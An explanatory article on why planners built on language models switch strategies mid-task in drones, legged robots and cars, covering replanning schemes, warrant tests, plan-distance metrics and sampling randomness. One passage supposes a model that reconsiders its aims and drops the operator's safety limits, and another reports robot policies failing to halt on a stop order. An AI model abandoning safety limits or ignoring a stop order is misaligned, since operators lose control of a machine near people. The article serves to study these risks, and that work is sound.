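# Strategy Switching in Robots, Drones and Vehicles Controlled by Language Models

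## How a language model directs a robot, drone or car

A large language model is a computer program that learns from huge amounts of text, and now usually images too, and produces its answers one small piece (a token) at a time. Since about 2022, engineers have been connecting such models to physical machines. A person can tell a drone in ordinary words to find a chair and photograph it, and the model works out what the drone should do. The model and any software built on it form the planner, which chooses the machine's next step or manoeuvre. A strategy is the general way to reach a goal, such as passing an obstacle on the left, and a plan is the sequence of steps that carries out the strategy.

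Strategy switching happens when the planner replaces one strategy with another partway through a task. This can be useful, as when a delivery robot turns round because a corridor is blocked. But if a drone starts to pass a tree on the left and then veers right, with nothing new in view to justify the change, it may hit the tree. How easily either kind of switch can happen depends on how engineers have connected the model to the machine and how often they let the model make decisions.

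### From an instruction to the motors

Most of these machines have four parts. Sensors such as cameras and gyroscopes measure the surroundings and the machine's own motion. The planner uses those measurements and the person's instruction to pick a step. An executor, which is ordinary software, translates the step into commands the machine accepts. The low-level controller, which usually runs on a small onboard computer, turns each command into motor power and keeps correcting the result.

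*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes DroneServer, which lets almost any language model command a drone. The operator types an instruction into a host program, which sends it to the model over the internet with descriptions of 98 tools. These are functions the model can request, such as taking off, going to a location, landing or reading the battery. To start a flight, the model requests the take-off tool. DroneServer checks the request against the drone's current state and, if it passes, converts it into a message in MAVLink, the standard language of open-source drones. The autopilot, the firmware on the drone's flight-control board, acknowledges the message and starts the climb. Its inner loops then adjust the propellers hundreds of times a second to hold the aircraft level. The outcome goes back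 to the model, which requests the next tool.

The language model at the top of this chain works in seconds, far more slowly than the dedicated controllers at the bottom. Ramos Silva and Burke had to add a waiting tool because of this. Without one, a model tends to request take-off and then horizontal flight in immediate succession, and the drone flies into the ground before it has gained height. By comparison, the dedicated controller on the racing drone in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* is a small neural network, with no language model, that sends motor commands 500 times a second.

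A hovering drone can tolerate a slow planner because its autopilot keeps it stable between commands and can hold position or fly home if the connection drops. A legged robot needs much faster commands if the planner has to move the joints itself. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, puts the requirement at roughly 83 commands a second. Language models answering without step-by-step reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4 replies a second, some 200 to 400 times too slow. For the balance tests, the researchers therefore froze the simulator while the model composed each reply, so the scores for joint-by-joint control are higher than a real robot would have reached with those models.

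Camera images and reasoning lengthen the delay further. In the same study, a turn with text alone usually took 2 to 8 seconds, and one or two camera images raised that to 5 to 15 seconds. With a high reasoning setting, typical turns of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 took 15 to 60 seconds, and some took up to three minutes. A robot walking at one metre a second would cover 15 to 60 metres during a typical turn at that setting. The extra reasoning mostly helped little. The clearest exception was Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, whose navigation score rose from 40 to 54 out of 100 between its lowest and highest adaptive reasoning settings.

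### Four ways to connect the model

The least abstract interface is direct control, in which the model sets motor torques or small movements of a robot's hand. The model receives the result of each action before choosing the next, so it can change strategy at every step. Models perform worst with this interface. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, Berman and colleagues found success rates between 0 and 5.5 percent.

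Engineers can instead have the model write code before the run. The program then reads the sensors and moves the machine without further help from the model, which removes the delay. Several models that failed when controlling a four-legged robot's motors directly were able to write controllers that kept it balanced. However, code fixed before the run can switch strategy only where the model wrote a branch. A program with the rule "if the way ahead is blocked, go left" has no instruction for when the left is blocked too. The same limit applies when the model trains a small neural network in advance. The model can choose what the training rewards, but it can't influence the machine once the network is running it.

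In a third arrangement, the model issues high-level commands during the run, while an existing controller handles balance and footing. The model might tell a robot dog to walk forward at a certain speed or to turn, then look at a new camera image. It can change strategy with each new command, but models do not necessarily get better at this as they improve at other skills. In one navigation task by Berman and colleagues, invisible walls stood between the robot and a visible goal, so the robot could succeed only by abandoning the direct route. Opus 4.7 scored 3 percent on this task, compared with 15 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Yet Opus 4.7 was 24 points better at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, which suggests that correcting a movement and abandoning a route are different skills.

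In the last arrangement, the language model supervises a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. The VLA proposes a movement, and the language model accepts, edits or replaces it. Either model can now change the robot's course, because the language model can overrule the VLA, and the VLA can change direction from one action chunk (a short sequence of motor commands generated together) to the next.

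Overruling the VLA can make the robot perform worse. On 40 familiar tasks, the robot did worse with any of the language models that Berman and colleagues tested supervising than with the VLA alone. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it stepped in where leaving the VLA alone would have worked. On three new tasks that the VLA could not complete by itself, Mythos Preview was the only supervisor to solve a significant share. Intervening readily therefore helps only when the VLA is going wrong, and the supervisor has to judge that while the arm is moving.

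### Planning once, on a trigger, or at every step

The interface determines what the model can command, and designers separately choose how often to call it. The simplest choice is once per instruction. In twelve of 22 earlier drone systems that Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed, the model wrote a program or a mission file and then had no further part in the flight. *PEACE* (2026) describes a recent drone system of this type, in which a language model produces one structured mission plan and conventional software carries it out. Such a system can't react closely to the scene, but a person can inspect the plan, and the controls don't have to wait for a slow model.

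A model that plans all of a robot's movements in advance must be right about the surroundings from the start, because it can't revise the plan later. Berman and colleagues tested this kind of planning by giving models a map of an L-shaped hallway and asking for the robot's complete sequence of movements, with no camera and no corrections. Models generally struggled at first and improved after a few practice runs. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after twenty practice runs. They had learned only the particular sequence of movements for the hallway.

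TypeFly, an early system for flying a small drone with GPT-4, took a middle way. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *TypeFly*, had the model write its plan in a compact programming language that includes a special instruction, `replan`. When the drone's software reaches that word, it stops the current plan at once and makes a replanning call, that is, a request to the planner for a new or revised plan during the task. The request contains the earlier plan and a description of what the camera now sees. Given the task "turn around and go to the apple", a plan made in one go would read:

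`turn_cw(180); goto('apple')`

A plan to fly to an apple behind the drone fails if a chair stands in the way, because the model wrote the plan before the drone had looked behind itself. With the new `replan` instruction, the model can write `turn_cw(180); replan` and plan the route once the drone has turned and the chair is in view.

Users can add their own conditions for replanning, so the model's plan does not have to include them all. For example, the drone can replan after turning more than 180 degrees or flying more than 10 metres, since the scene has probably changed by then. Errors in the code and mechanical faults also trigger a new plan. For smaller decisions, TypeFly has a tool called `probe`, which sends the model a question such as "Any food target here?" in mid-flight and gets a reply of a word or two. The reply selects a branch of the plan without changing it.

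Chen and colleagues were economising on time. They found that the delay of a call to GPT-4 roughly followed

latency = *a* · *N*ₚ + *b* · *N*ₒ + *c*

where *N*ₚ is the number of tokens the model reads, *N*ₒ the number it writes, and *c* the delay from the network and the provider's queue. In their measurements *b* was about 2,800 times *a*, so almost all the controllable delay came from writing. A long plan therefore holds up the start unless the drone can act on the first lines while the model is still writing the rest, which TypeFly allowed. Frequent short plans avoid the long wait but pay *c* again on every call.

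At the far end, the model makes a new decision at every step. The best-known pattern is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model writes a line of reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and repeats the cycle. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) describes a version for drones. On each call, the model receives the instruction, the current camera frame and its last five actions, and returns one of four actions: fly toward a point in the image, rotate, hold still and deliberate, or declare that it has arrived.

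This scheme is the most responsive of the three, but it does the least to keep a strategy in place. In TypeFly, the rest of the plan stands until something triggers a replacement. A drone that instead chooses each action from the latest picture and a few past moves will keep passing the tree on the left only if the model picks that route again on each call.

### What current models can do

The most detailed test of drone skills is Drone-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs built in consultation with Anthropic. As Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes it, the overall job is to find a particular person in an office and follow them with a small quadrotor. Andon Labs split the job into five sub-tasks and ran 15 models from three developers on simulated versions of them:

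- Reconstruct: turn video of the office into a 3D model and an obstacle map.
- Localize: work out from the drone's current view where it is on the map.
- Navigate: plan a path between rooms and fly it, correcting for drift.
- Detect: pick out the person from a reference photograph.
- Follow: keep the person in view at a steady distance.

The models write the software for these sub-tasks before the run, so the benchmark measures little of a model's judgement in flight. A sub-task counts as done when the result matches a baseline that Andon's staff, who were not full-time roboticists, produced using coding agents. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 15 models, passed the baseline on every sub-task except Reconstruct, where the best result was about 47 percent of the baseline. On the real drone, its software detected and followed people better than the baseline did. But the drone could not get from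 room to room, because mistakes in the map led to mistakes in localization and navigation. At one point it flew into a wall that the software had mistaken for a doorway.

Those results come from the best runs. Over ten simulated runs, Fable 5 reached the baseline at least once on four of the five sub-tasks, but its average performance reached it on only three. Anthropic estimates that average performance is about six months behind the best single runs. The average matters more for a machine in service, because it gets one run at a time. The tests also used slow flight and a single floor plan.

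Newer models have scored higher. World Journal's *危險無人機？*, a Chinese-language article that relays reporting by the news site SFGATE, gives scores above 90 percent for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, nearly the same as the human-written code. The article doesn't break down the scores by sub-task, so it doesn't show whether reconstruction has caught up.

In *DrivingBench*, by Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, language models drove a real Toyota Corolla through a course of cones, choosing one command at a time during the run, with a human supervisor ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra covered 49 percent of the course on its first attempt and all of it on the second. The best of Fable 5.1's three attempts covered 45 percent. According to *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle*, a Czech report on the project from Auto.cz, Astra checked the scene every five to six seconds, whereas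 the driving model in openpilot, the open-source software that carried out its commands, is designed to update 20 times a second. The car could keep moving while Astra chose its next command, and the new command could replace the old one before it ran out.

Astra succeeded by changing its approach between attempts. It concluded that it had driven too fast on a straight, at up to 1.5 metres a second, and had reacted late to the next bend. On the second attempt it commanded no more than 0.8 metres a second and began its turns earlier. Even then, the car could travel four to five metres between looks, and its average speed over the whole run was about 1.5 kilometres an hour.

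Results like these are changing the long-held view among researchers that language models might suit high-level planning but were too slow, and too poor at spatial and physical understanding, to take full control of a robot. In *Robot-Use Agents* (September 2026), Phillip Isola, who works on computer vision at MIT, writes that these limitations "are starting to melt away", though he grants that dedicated systems still perform far better and that delay and reliability remain problems. The test results support him more clearly on spatial skill than on speed. He also points out that a planner in the cloud needs no new hardware on the robot, only a software update that gives it access to the robot's sensors and motors. If he is right, slow planners will soon be directing machines that were never designed to wait several seconds for a decision.

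## What counts as a change of strategy, and when it is a fault

A drone whose planner replies every few seconds will change something with almost every reply. Most of these changes are harmless, such as flying half a metre higher or adding a waypoint. Before we can call a change a fault, we have to say what changed, and four levels are enough to describe this.

Strategy and plan are the two levels between the goal, which is the result the person wants, and the single actions that make up the plan. For a drone, the goal might be to deliver a parcel to an address, the strategy to land on the lawn behind the house, and one action to descend two metres. A change at one level usually forces changes at the levels below it but not at those above. If a gust slows the drone's descent, only an action has changed. If the drone lands on the roof instead, it has a new strategy and a new plan but the same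 goal.

The size of an edit doesn't reliably indicate its level. Replacing `goto(lawn)` with `goto(roof)` alters one word and changes the strategy, while adding ten waypoints to get around a crane may leave the strategy as it was. The levels also depend on the task. Landing on the lawn is a strategy when the task is to deliver a parcel, but it is the goal when the task is to control the descent. People who count changes of strategy therefore have to agree on the levels first, or they may get different counts from the same flight.

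### Repair, replacement and new orders

Research on automated planning treats changing a plan as solving a new problem. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, write the original problem as a pair ⟨*I*, *G*⟩, where *I* is the initial state of the world and *G* is the set of goals. When either changes, the problem becomes ⟨*I*′, *G*′⟩. The planner must then find a plan that solves the new problem and respects any constraints left by the old plan. If there are none, it can start from scratch.

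When only the state of the world has changed, the planner can repair the plan or replace it. A repair keeps most of the steps and changes those that no longer work, such as a route leg that a crane now blocks. A replacement discards the whole sequence, although the new one may still follow the old strategy. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared the two in *Plan stability* and found that repair preserved more of the original plan and produced the new plan more efficiently. Preserving steps is useful when other people depend on the plan. As Talamadupula and colleagues point out, someone may have to pass each change on to others, explain it to a supervisor or simulate it again.

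A change of goal alters *G*, as when a parcel should now go to the neighbour. An operator can also order a change of goal or strategy, in which case the reason for the change lies outside the planner. A drone that obeys five contradictory orders in a minute will fly erratically because of the operator's indecision.

### A test for warrant

A change of plan is a warranted revision if new information justifies it after counting the cost of changing. Written as a test, the planner should change only if

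*V*(new) − *V*(current) > *C*

where *V* is the expected value of finishing the task by each plan from the machine's present position, given everything the planner knows now, and *C* is the cost of changing over. Effort already spent on the current plan counts only so far as it has brought the machine closer to finishing. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, a study of indecisive and compulsive behaviour in robots, proposes much the same rule for controllers: replan only if the projected improvement passes a threshold and repays the cost of the switch.

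That cost can be large, and it can depend on the direction of the change. *Anticipatory Gait Switching for Quadrupeds via Look-Ahead MDP Planning* (Aladum, Peel and Ahmed, 2026) uses the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that trots on smooth ground and has a slower climbing gait for rough ground. It switches from climbing to trotting almost seamlessly. To switch from trotting to climbing, it has to stop and wait for the new gait to engage, or it may stumble or keep trotting. The planning software therefore penalizes every switch and any time at a standstill, and weighs these penalties against those for using the wrong gait, which are far higher for trotting on rough ground than for using the climbing gait on smooth ground. Because the software also takes into account the terrain further ahead, it can start the slow switch before the robot reaches rough ground.

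Effects on other people can also add to *C*. If a colleague is already walking to the lawn to collect the parcel, switching to the roof wastes their trip.

A planner can fail the test in two opposite ways. Vacillation means switching repeatedly between strategies when no new information justifies the switches. A single unjustified switch is a mistake, but it isn't vacillation. Perseveration means keeping to a plan after the evidence shows it has failed or become dangerous.

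Someone who sees only the motion often can't apply the test, because they can't see the planner's information or estimates. A drone that turns away from an empty lawn may have received a low-battery warning. If a drone hovers steadily, its planner may be repeatedly comparing two nearly equal plans without starting either, a pattern Howard calls paralysis.

Howard also describes a drive in the Czech Republic during which closures forced a driver off the motorway. The sat-nav kept directing the car back to the closed section, so it went round the same loop several times. From above, the car would have seemed to be vacillating between two routes. This was actually perseveration, because the sat-nav had not registered the closure and selected the same route every time. To tell the two apart, an observer needs the planner's inputs and its scores for the alternatives. A model's own explanation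 is not a safe substitute, since the decision it states can differ from the motion it plans (the say-do gap).

### One drone and two landing sites

Suppose the parcel drone can land on a lawn or on a flat roof. Its planner rates each site out of 100 and sets a 5-point penalty for diverting. At the start the lawn scores 81 and the roof 80, so the drone heads for the lawn.

**A person walks onto the lawn.** The lawn's score drops to 10. Diverting to the roof now gains 70 points, more than the 5-point penalty for switching, so it is a warranted revision. If the person leaves a few seconds later and the scores return to 81 for the lawn and 80 for the roof, the drone should still continue to the roof, because a one-point gain is less than the penalty for switching again.

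*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) reports a benefit from this kind of revision in a robot that packed a drawer. A monitor made the robot switch to its second-best plan when uncertainty about the current motion became high, and the success rate in an unfamiliar setting rose from 67.5 to 74.0 percent. The researchers had to calibrate the monitor by hand for each task, so people still decided when the evidence was strong enough to justify a switch.

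**The sites score almost equally, and the choice alternates.** Nothing moves, but small errors in the camera's estimates shift the scores by a point or two. The roof leads by 82 to 79, then the lawn by 81 to 80. A planner that picks the higher-scoring site at every call will keep turning the drone round. No lead exceeds 5 points, so none of the turns is warranted and the drone is vacillating. In the grid worlds that Howard describes, a robot's first step can change because of a rounding error or the order in which the software lists two equal routes.

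If a machine reverses a switch like this while its information and circumstances stay the same, at least one of the two switches was unwarranted, even if nobody can tell which. If the switch from lawn to roof was worth its cost *C*₁, then *V*(roof) − *V*(lawn) > *C*₁. If the switch back was worth its cost *C*₂, then *V*(lawn) − *V*(roof) > *C*₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 > *C*₁ + *C*₂, which is impossible unless a cost is negative.

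A drone keeps approaching a lawn that is blocked by a marquee. This is perseveration if the planner has received a camera image showing the marquee but doesn't change the plan. If the camera missed the marquee, the fault lies in perception, because the planner had no evidence to act on.

The operator's order to land on the roof justifies switching from the lawn, even though the lawn scores one point higher, because landing on the roof is now part of the goal. Only a new danger on the roof would be a reason to hold back. If the drone keeps heading for the lawn, it is perseverating, and learned robot policies often do something similar.

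*DeRail* (2026) tested this by changing the instruction while simulated robot arms were already moving. With π0.5, a VLA, the arm completed the new task in 90.0 percent of trials on one benchmark when the change came at step 10, but in 34.4 percent when it came at step 25. The researchers had deleted the unused part of the old action chunk and cleared the stored context, so leftover commands can't explain the result. They argue that the image itself kept the model on the old task, because in training a gripper close to an object had nearly always gone on to grasp it. A correction that pushed the arm away from the motion associated with competing tasks raised the success rate at step 25 to 44.4 percent. The researchers also trained a policy on the instruction "remain still", but it often failed to stop when that order arrived partway through a task, so an operator may not be able to halt such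 a robot by telling it to stop.

### Two meanings of commitment

Papers on planners use "commitment" to mean either how far a plan relies on facts that nobody has observed yet, or how long the machine keeps a plan after adopting it.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies plans that rely on unobserved facts. In one of its text-based tests, a model had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing which rooms were connected. An "aggressive" planner guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin and replanned only when a move failed. A "conservative" planner used only the connections it had seen and planned as far as the next unexplored room.

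The conservative and aggressive planners solved a similar share of the problems. The conservative planner made far fewer failed moves, while the aggressive one needed about 40 percent fewer calls to the model if it had accurate statistics about the layout, but saved little without them. In a related version, the model wrote a formal description of the building for a conventional planner to solve. It tended to treat the statistics as facts, so it could list a door where a connection was present only 83 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning where failures are serious or irreversible. That would cover most flights near people, though they have not tested the advice outside text environments.

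*When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) uses the other sense. Its controller has a commit window, which is the minimum number of steps a new plan must run before another can replace it. It also has a cooldown. The commit window starts from the last change of plan and the cooldown starts from the last replanning call, so a call that leaves the plan unchanged restarts only the cooldown.

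How far ahead a machine plans and how firmly it keeps to the plan can vary independently. A drone might plan a complete route through an unfamiliar building and drop it at the first closed door. Another might plan only to the next visible corner, yet keep to that plan for ten seconds whatever appears. *WAVE-Go* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a robot with wheeled legs that plans far ahead but can drop the plan partway through. It predicts 16 commands ahead and authorises 4, 8 or all 16 of them, depending on the estimated risk. Before sending each command, it checks the latest sensor data, and it cancels the remaining commands if, say, an obstacle has come too close. Compared with an interruptible version that always authorised four commands, it replanned 51.2 percent less often and its success rate was 4 percentage points higher.

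Vacillation is the fault of dropping a plan too soon, and perseveration is the fault of keeping one too long. But when a plan contains many guesses, the machine will encounter more surprises, so the planner will have more good reasons to change it.

### Measuring change

The plan distance of Fox and colleagues counts the actions that appear in only one of two plans:

*D*(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

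Here π is the old plan and π′ the new one. The first term counts the actions the new plan has lost, and the second counts those it has added. Take the old plan `goto(lawn), inspect, descend, land` and three possible successors:

| New plan | Lost | Added | Distance | Same strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `goto(roof), inspect, descend, land` | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| `climb, goto(P), goto(Q), goto(lawn), inspect, descend, land` | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
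| `goto(lawn), descend, inspect, land` | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The detour through points P and Q scores higher than the change of landing site, so the distance measures how much of the plan has changed, not whether the strategy has changed. The last plan scores zero even though the drone now descends before inspecting the ground.

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, object to ignoring the order of actions in this way. Their method finds the longest series of actions that both plans contain in the same order, counts the actions in each plan that fall outside it, and divides the total by the combined length of the plans. For the last row of the table, that gives (1 + 1) / (4 + 4) = 0.25. They also compare the states in which the two plans should end, so a plan that should leave a drone on the roof counts as different from one that should leave it on the lawn, however few steps differ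 between them.

Even a good measure of similarity between plans may miss what matters to other people. Talamadupula and colleagues compared replanning methods on simulated warehouse tasks. Some methods preserved the old actions, while others preserved the promises that other agents depended on. Preserving actions and preserving promises turned out to be poor substitutes for each other. For example, a planner could keep nearly every step of a parcel delivery and still change the one a colleague was relying on.

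Plan distance also doesn't account for time, but switches per minute does. If the planner's choices over 30 seconds are lawn, roof, lawn, roof, roof, lawn, it has switched four times, or eight times a minute. To detect thrashing between two corridors, Howard counts only alternations made while the two best plans are nearly tied. This comes closer to measuring vacillation because it excludes switches that followed a large change in the scores.

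A low switching rate doesn't prove good judgement, since the drone that descends onto the marquee never switches. When Li and colleagues removed their robot's ability to interrupt a sequence, it replanned less, but it also succeeded less often and had more collisions. Aladum and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how often the robot switches too late and how long it spends in an ineffective gait. Their look-ahead software did better on both than a carefully tuned system that reacted only to nearby terrain.

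Agents that work only with text can also be steady without being correct. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had the language model Llama-3.1-70B research each of 100 questions ten times, and compared its internal states across the ten runs. When the states had converged by the fourth step, the runs tended to be more alike in length. But the similarity of the states did not distinguish questions the model reliably got right from those it confidently got wrong. Telling the model to commit to one line of reasoning made its runs 28 percent less variable than adding neutral text of the same length did, but it did not improve accuracy. The study did not count switches within a run, so it offers only indirect evidence about strategy switching in a moving machine.

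### The planning stack

A planner should hardly ever reconsider some of its aims, even when it changes strategy. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, describe an agent's aims as a "planning stack", with the most general at the top. For the parcel drone, the stack might run from "stay within the operator's safety limits" through "deliver the parcel" and "land on the lawn" to "descend two metres". When a marquee covers the lawn, the planner has to remove "land on the lawn" and everything below it, then plan again from "deliver the parcel". A planner that can't do this will perseverate, which here means it will keep trying to land on the lawn.

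Lucassen and colleagues propose that an agent should step back when planning afresh from some item in the stack, with all the information it now has, would change its next action. Stepping back sooner wastes time working out the same action again, while stepping back later wastes time on a plan the agent would have dropped if it had replanned. They don't expect real agents to follow the rule exactly, because rebuilding the plan from every level before each action would be slow and use a lot of computation.

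The criterion also ignores what a moving machine loses by changing strategy. When the lawn and the roof are almost equally good, replanning can produce a different answer by chance, so a drone that followed the criterion strictly would keep switching between them.

Lucassen and colleagues, however, are mainly concerned with the top of the stack. Suppose a model would give up the safety limits if it ever examined them closely, perhaps because they would make a delivery late. It behaves well as long as it never reconsiders them. But if it reconsiders every level whenever this might change its next action, it will eventually reach the safety limits, so the skill that lets it recover when a lawn is blocked could also make it unsafe.

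The evidence for this is early and comes from old models. Lucassen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to start solving quadratic equations by factoring, and interrupted them to ask whether another approach would be better. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, roughly as the criterion predicts, while GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern. In a separate test with cards from the game Dominion, GPT-4 always chose to remove a contradiction in its preferences when the researchers pointed one out, but a preference between cards is very different from a safety limit.

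Much depends on whether a model that learns to abandon bad routes also learns to reconsider its most general aims. Lucassen and colleagues suspect that it does, because they think stepping back has to be a very general skill to be useful. The robot tests by Berman and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since Opus 4.7 got better at correcting turns but worse at abandoning a blocked route. If skill at one level carries over so poorly to the next, a model might learn to give up a landing site without becoming any more likely to give up its safety limits, but nobody has shown that this holds for a model's most general aims.

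## Why language-model planners change strategy during a task

A drone may switch from landing on a lawn to landing on a roof because of the scene, the text its planner received, or the way a language model produces answers. These causes often combine. For example, a slightly different camera image can make two landing sites look equally good, and the choice between them is then random.

### Chance in the model's answer

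At each step of writing an answer, a language model computes a score *z* for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose the next token must be "lawn" or "roof", and "lawn" scores 2.2 higher. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "lawn" about 90 percent of the time, and at 0.5 about 99 percent. At zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token.

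Many planners reason in writing before they choose, so chance can also affect the reasoning that leads to the choice. The reasoning may start with the size of the lawn in one sample and the distance to the roof in another, which can lead to different choices.

A temperature of zero removes the random draw but not all the variation. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first, and 0.6 if the last two are. A server that answers many users at once may add the same numbers in a different order at different times. The differences are tiny and affect which token the model picks only when two tokens have almost the same score, but one changed token can alter everything the model writes after it.

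The same model can therefore succeed in one flight and fail in another from the same starting point. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) had language models direct ten simulated drones into a star formation, running each model ten times from identical starting conditions. Only the models' answers could differ between runs. GPT-5.2 succeeded in six of its ten runs and GLM 4.7 in five. The result doesn't show how often either model changed strategy within a flight.

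A planner's choices can vary more between runs when its instructions leave gaps. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 as the planner for two robots in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*. When a simulated farm robot's battery ran low, the planner interrupted its plant scans and sent it to charge, which was a warranted revision. But the instructions did not specify a charge level, and the planner chose 80 percent in some runs and 90 or 100 percent in others.

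The little evidence available doesn't clearly support removing as much randomness as possible as a remedy. In *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash at three temperatures on five easy missions for a simulated drone. The success rate was 40.0 percent at a temperature of zero, 57.1 percent at 0.7 and 46.7 percent at 1.0. They suggest that some randomness helps a drone recover from early mistakes. This is plausible because a planner without randomness will tend to repeat a failed move if it receives the same image afterward. However, the success rate had a standard deviation of 17.9 points across five repetitions with identical settings, so the differences between temperatures may be noise.

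### A new decision at every call

A language model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so the surrounding software has to send it everything it needs each time. If the software leaves out the current strategy, the model can only infer it from the rest of the text or choose again.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, the planner receives a record of its last five movements, such as a point in the image and a distance to fly, but not the reasons for them. For example, the model might steer left round a tree because there is a fence on the right. Once the fence is out of view, the input to the next call includes the tree and some moves to the left, but nothing to show that the right is blocked.

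Engineers can add the missing reasons. Lima and colleagues' planner writes a short plan before it acts. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot's planner a scratchpad where it can write plans and reread them later. Such notes keep a strategy in place only if the model reads and follows them.

An instruction to be consistent has the same weakness. In a single prompt, Navaratnarajah and colleagues told their models not to alternate between opposite movements and to keep to a direction for one or two steps, but also not to repeat an action more than twice without reassessing it. A model has to balance these rules again on every call, and nothing outside the model enforces them. Some of the models still used up their steps circling near landmarks.

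### How many switches chance alone would produce

A simple calculation shows why frequent calls are risky. Suppose a planner chooses between two strategies, A and B, and nothing in the scene changes. At each call it picks A with probability *p*, regardless of what it picked before. Two successive calls differ if the planner picks A and then B, or B and then A. Each of these has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance of a switch is 2*p*(1 − *p*). A run of *n* calls has *n* − 1 successive pairs, which gives

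expected switches = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*n* − 1)

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 20, the result is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 19, or about 3.4 switches. The planner prefers A nine times out of ten, and still only about one run in eight passes without a switch:

| Probability of picking A | Expected switches in 20 calls | Runs with no switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | almost none |
| 0.8 | 6.1 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 12% |
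| 0.95 | 1.8 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 82% |

The number of switches grows with the number of calls. On a 100-second flight, a planner with *p* = 0.9 that answers every five seconds makes 20 calls and about 3.4 switches. One that answers every second makes 100 calls and about 18 switches. A faster model can react sooner to new danger, but it also has more chances to drop a good strategy for no reason.

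In real planners, each choice depends partly on earlier ones. When a drone choosing between a lawn and a roof flies towards the lawn, the lawn becomes a better choice on the next call because it is now closer and the roof is farther away. The list of recent actions may also make the model more likely to continue as before. Both effects reduce switching. A rule against repeating actions can increase it, as can a tendency to try the alternative whenever progress is slow.

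If *p* stays constant, a correlation *r* between successive choices captures these effects:

expected switches = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)(*n* − 1)

When *r* is 0.8, the number of switches falls from 3.4 to about 0.7. When *r* is negative, the planner switches more often than it would if its choices were independent. In the extreme case, with *p* = 0.5 and *r* = −1, it alternates on every call and makes 19 switches.

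In practice *p* also changes, usually most where the routes divide, so the formula is more useful as a baseline than as a forecast. It gives the expected number of switches for a planner that stores no strategy, in a scene where nothing happens.

### Near-ties and small changes in the input

The model switches most often when *p* is close to 0.5, as with the lawn and the roof, which scored within a point or two of each other. Moving the camera slightly or reordering the list of options can then change the model's choice.

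Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, tested how well vision-language models handle reordered answers. They showed the models images of road scenes and asked human-written multiple-choice questions over several rounds, changing only the order of the four options. In the stricter version of the test, a model got credit only if it chose the right answer in every round.

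Every model did worse under the stricter rule. GPT-4o fell from 76.2 to 66.1 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 79.1 to 69.1 percent. CogVLM-17B had the largest drop, from 53.1 to 29.3 percent.

Chang and colleagues give two explanations for the drop that don't fit together well. They attribute it to preferences that shift when the options change position, but elsewhere they attribute most of it to random guessing and estimate the effect of prompt sensitivity at roughly 0.5 to 1.2 points.

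Guessing probably accounts for much of the drop, though not all of it in every model. If GPT-4o knew some answers and picked at random among four options for the rest, it would have to know about 68.3 percent of the answers to score 76.2 percent in one round. It would still get those right however often the options moved, so its score could not fall below 68.3 percent, but it fell to 66.1. For CogVLM, the same calculation gives a minimum of 37.5 percent, but it scored 29.3.

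If a model is sensitive to order, designers can make the software always list objects and options in the same order. That won't help if the model is guessing, because it may answer differently even when the text is identical.

These tests used questions about pictures rather than driving, and GPT-4o is several generations old. They show that such inconsistency is possible, but they can't be used to estimate *p* for a current planner on the road.

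A robot planner's behavior also depends on the wording of its instructions. Lima and colleagues found that they often had to state a safety rule in several parts of the prompt, and the planner still occasionally broke one during long tasks. The planner was supposed to check regularly for events such as an emergency stop, but it checked irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession. Repeated changes to the prompt did not fix this.

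### Too little context, or too much

A planner's input usually grows during a task, as the software adds each new image, action and result. Eventually the software may have to cut something. If it cuts the message that a corridor was locked, that corridor looks like an untried option, and the robot may go back to it. If it keeps everything, the planner may find it hard to pick out that message among hundreds of others.

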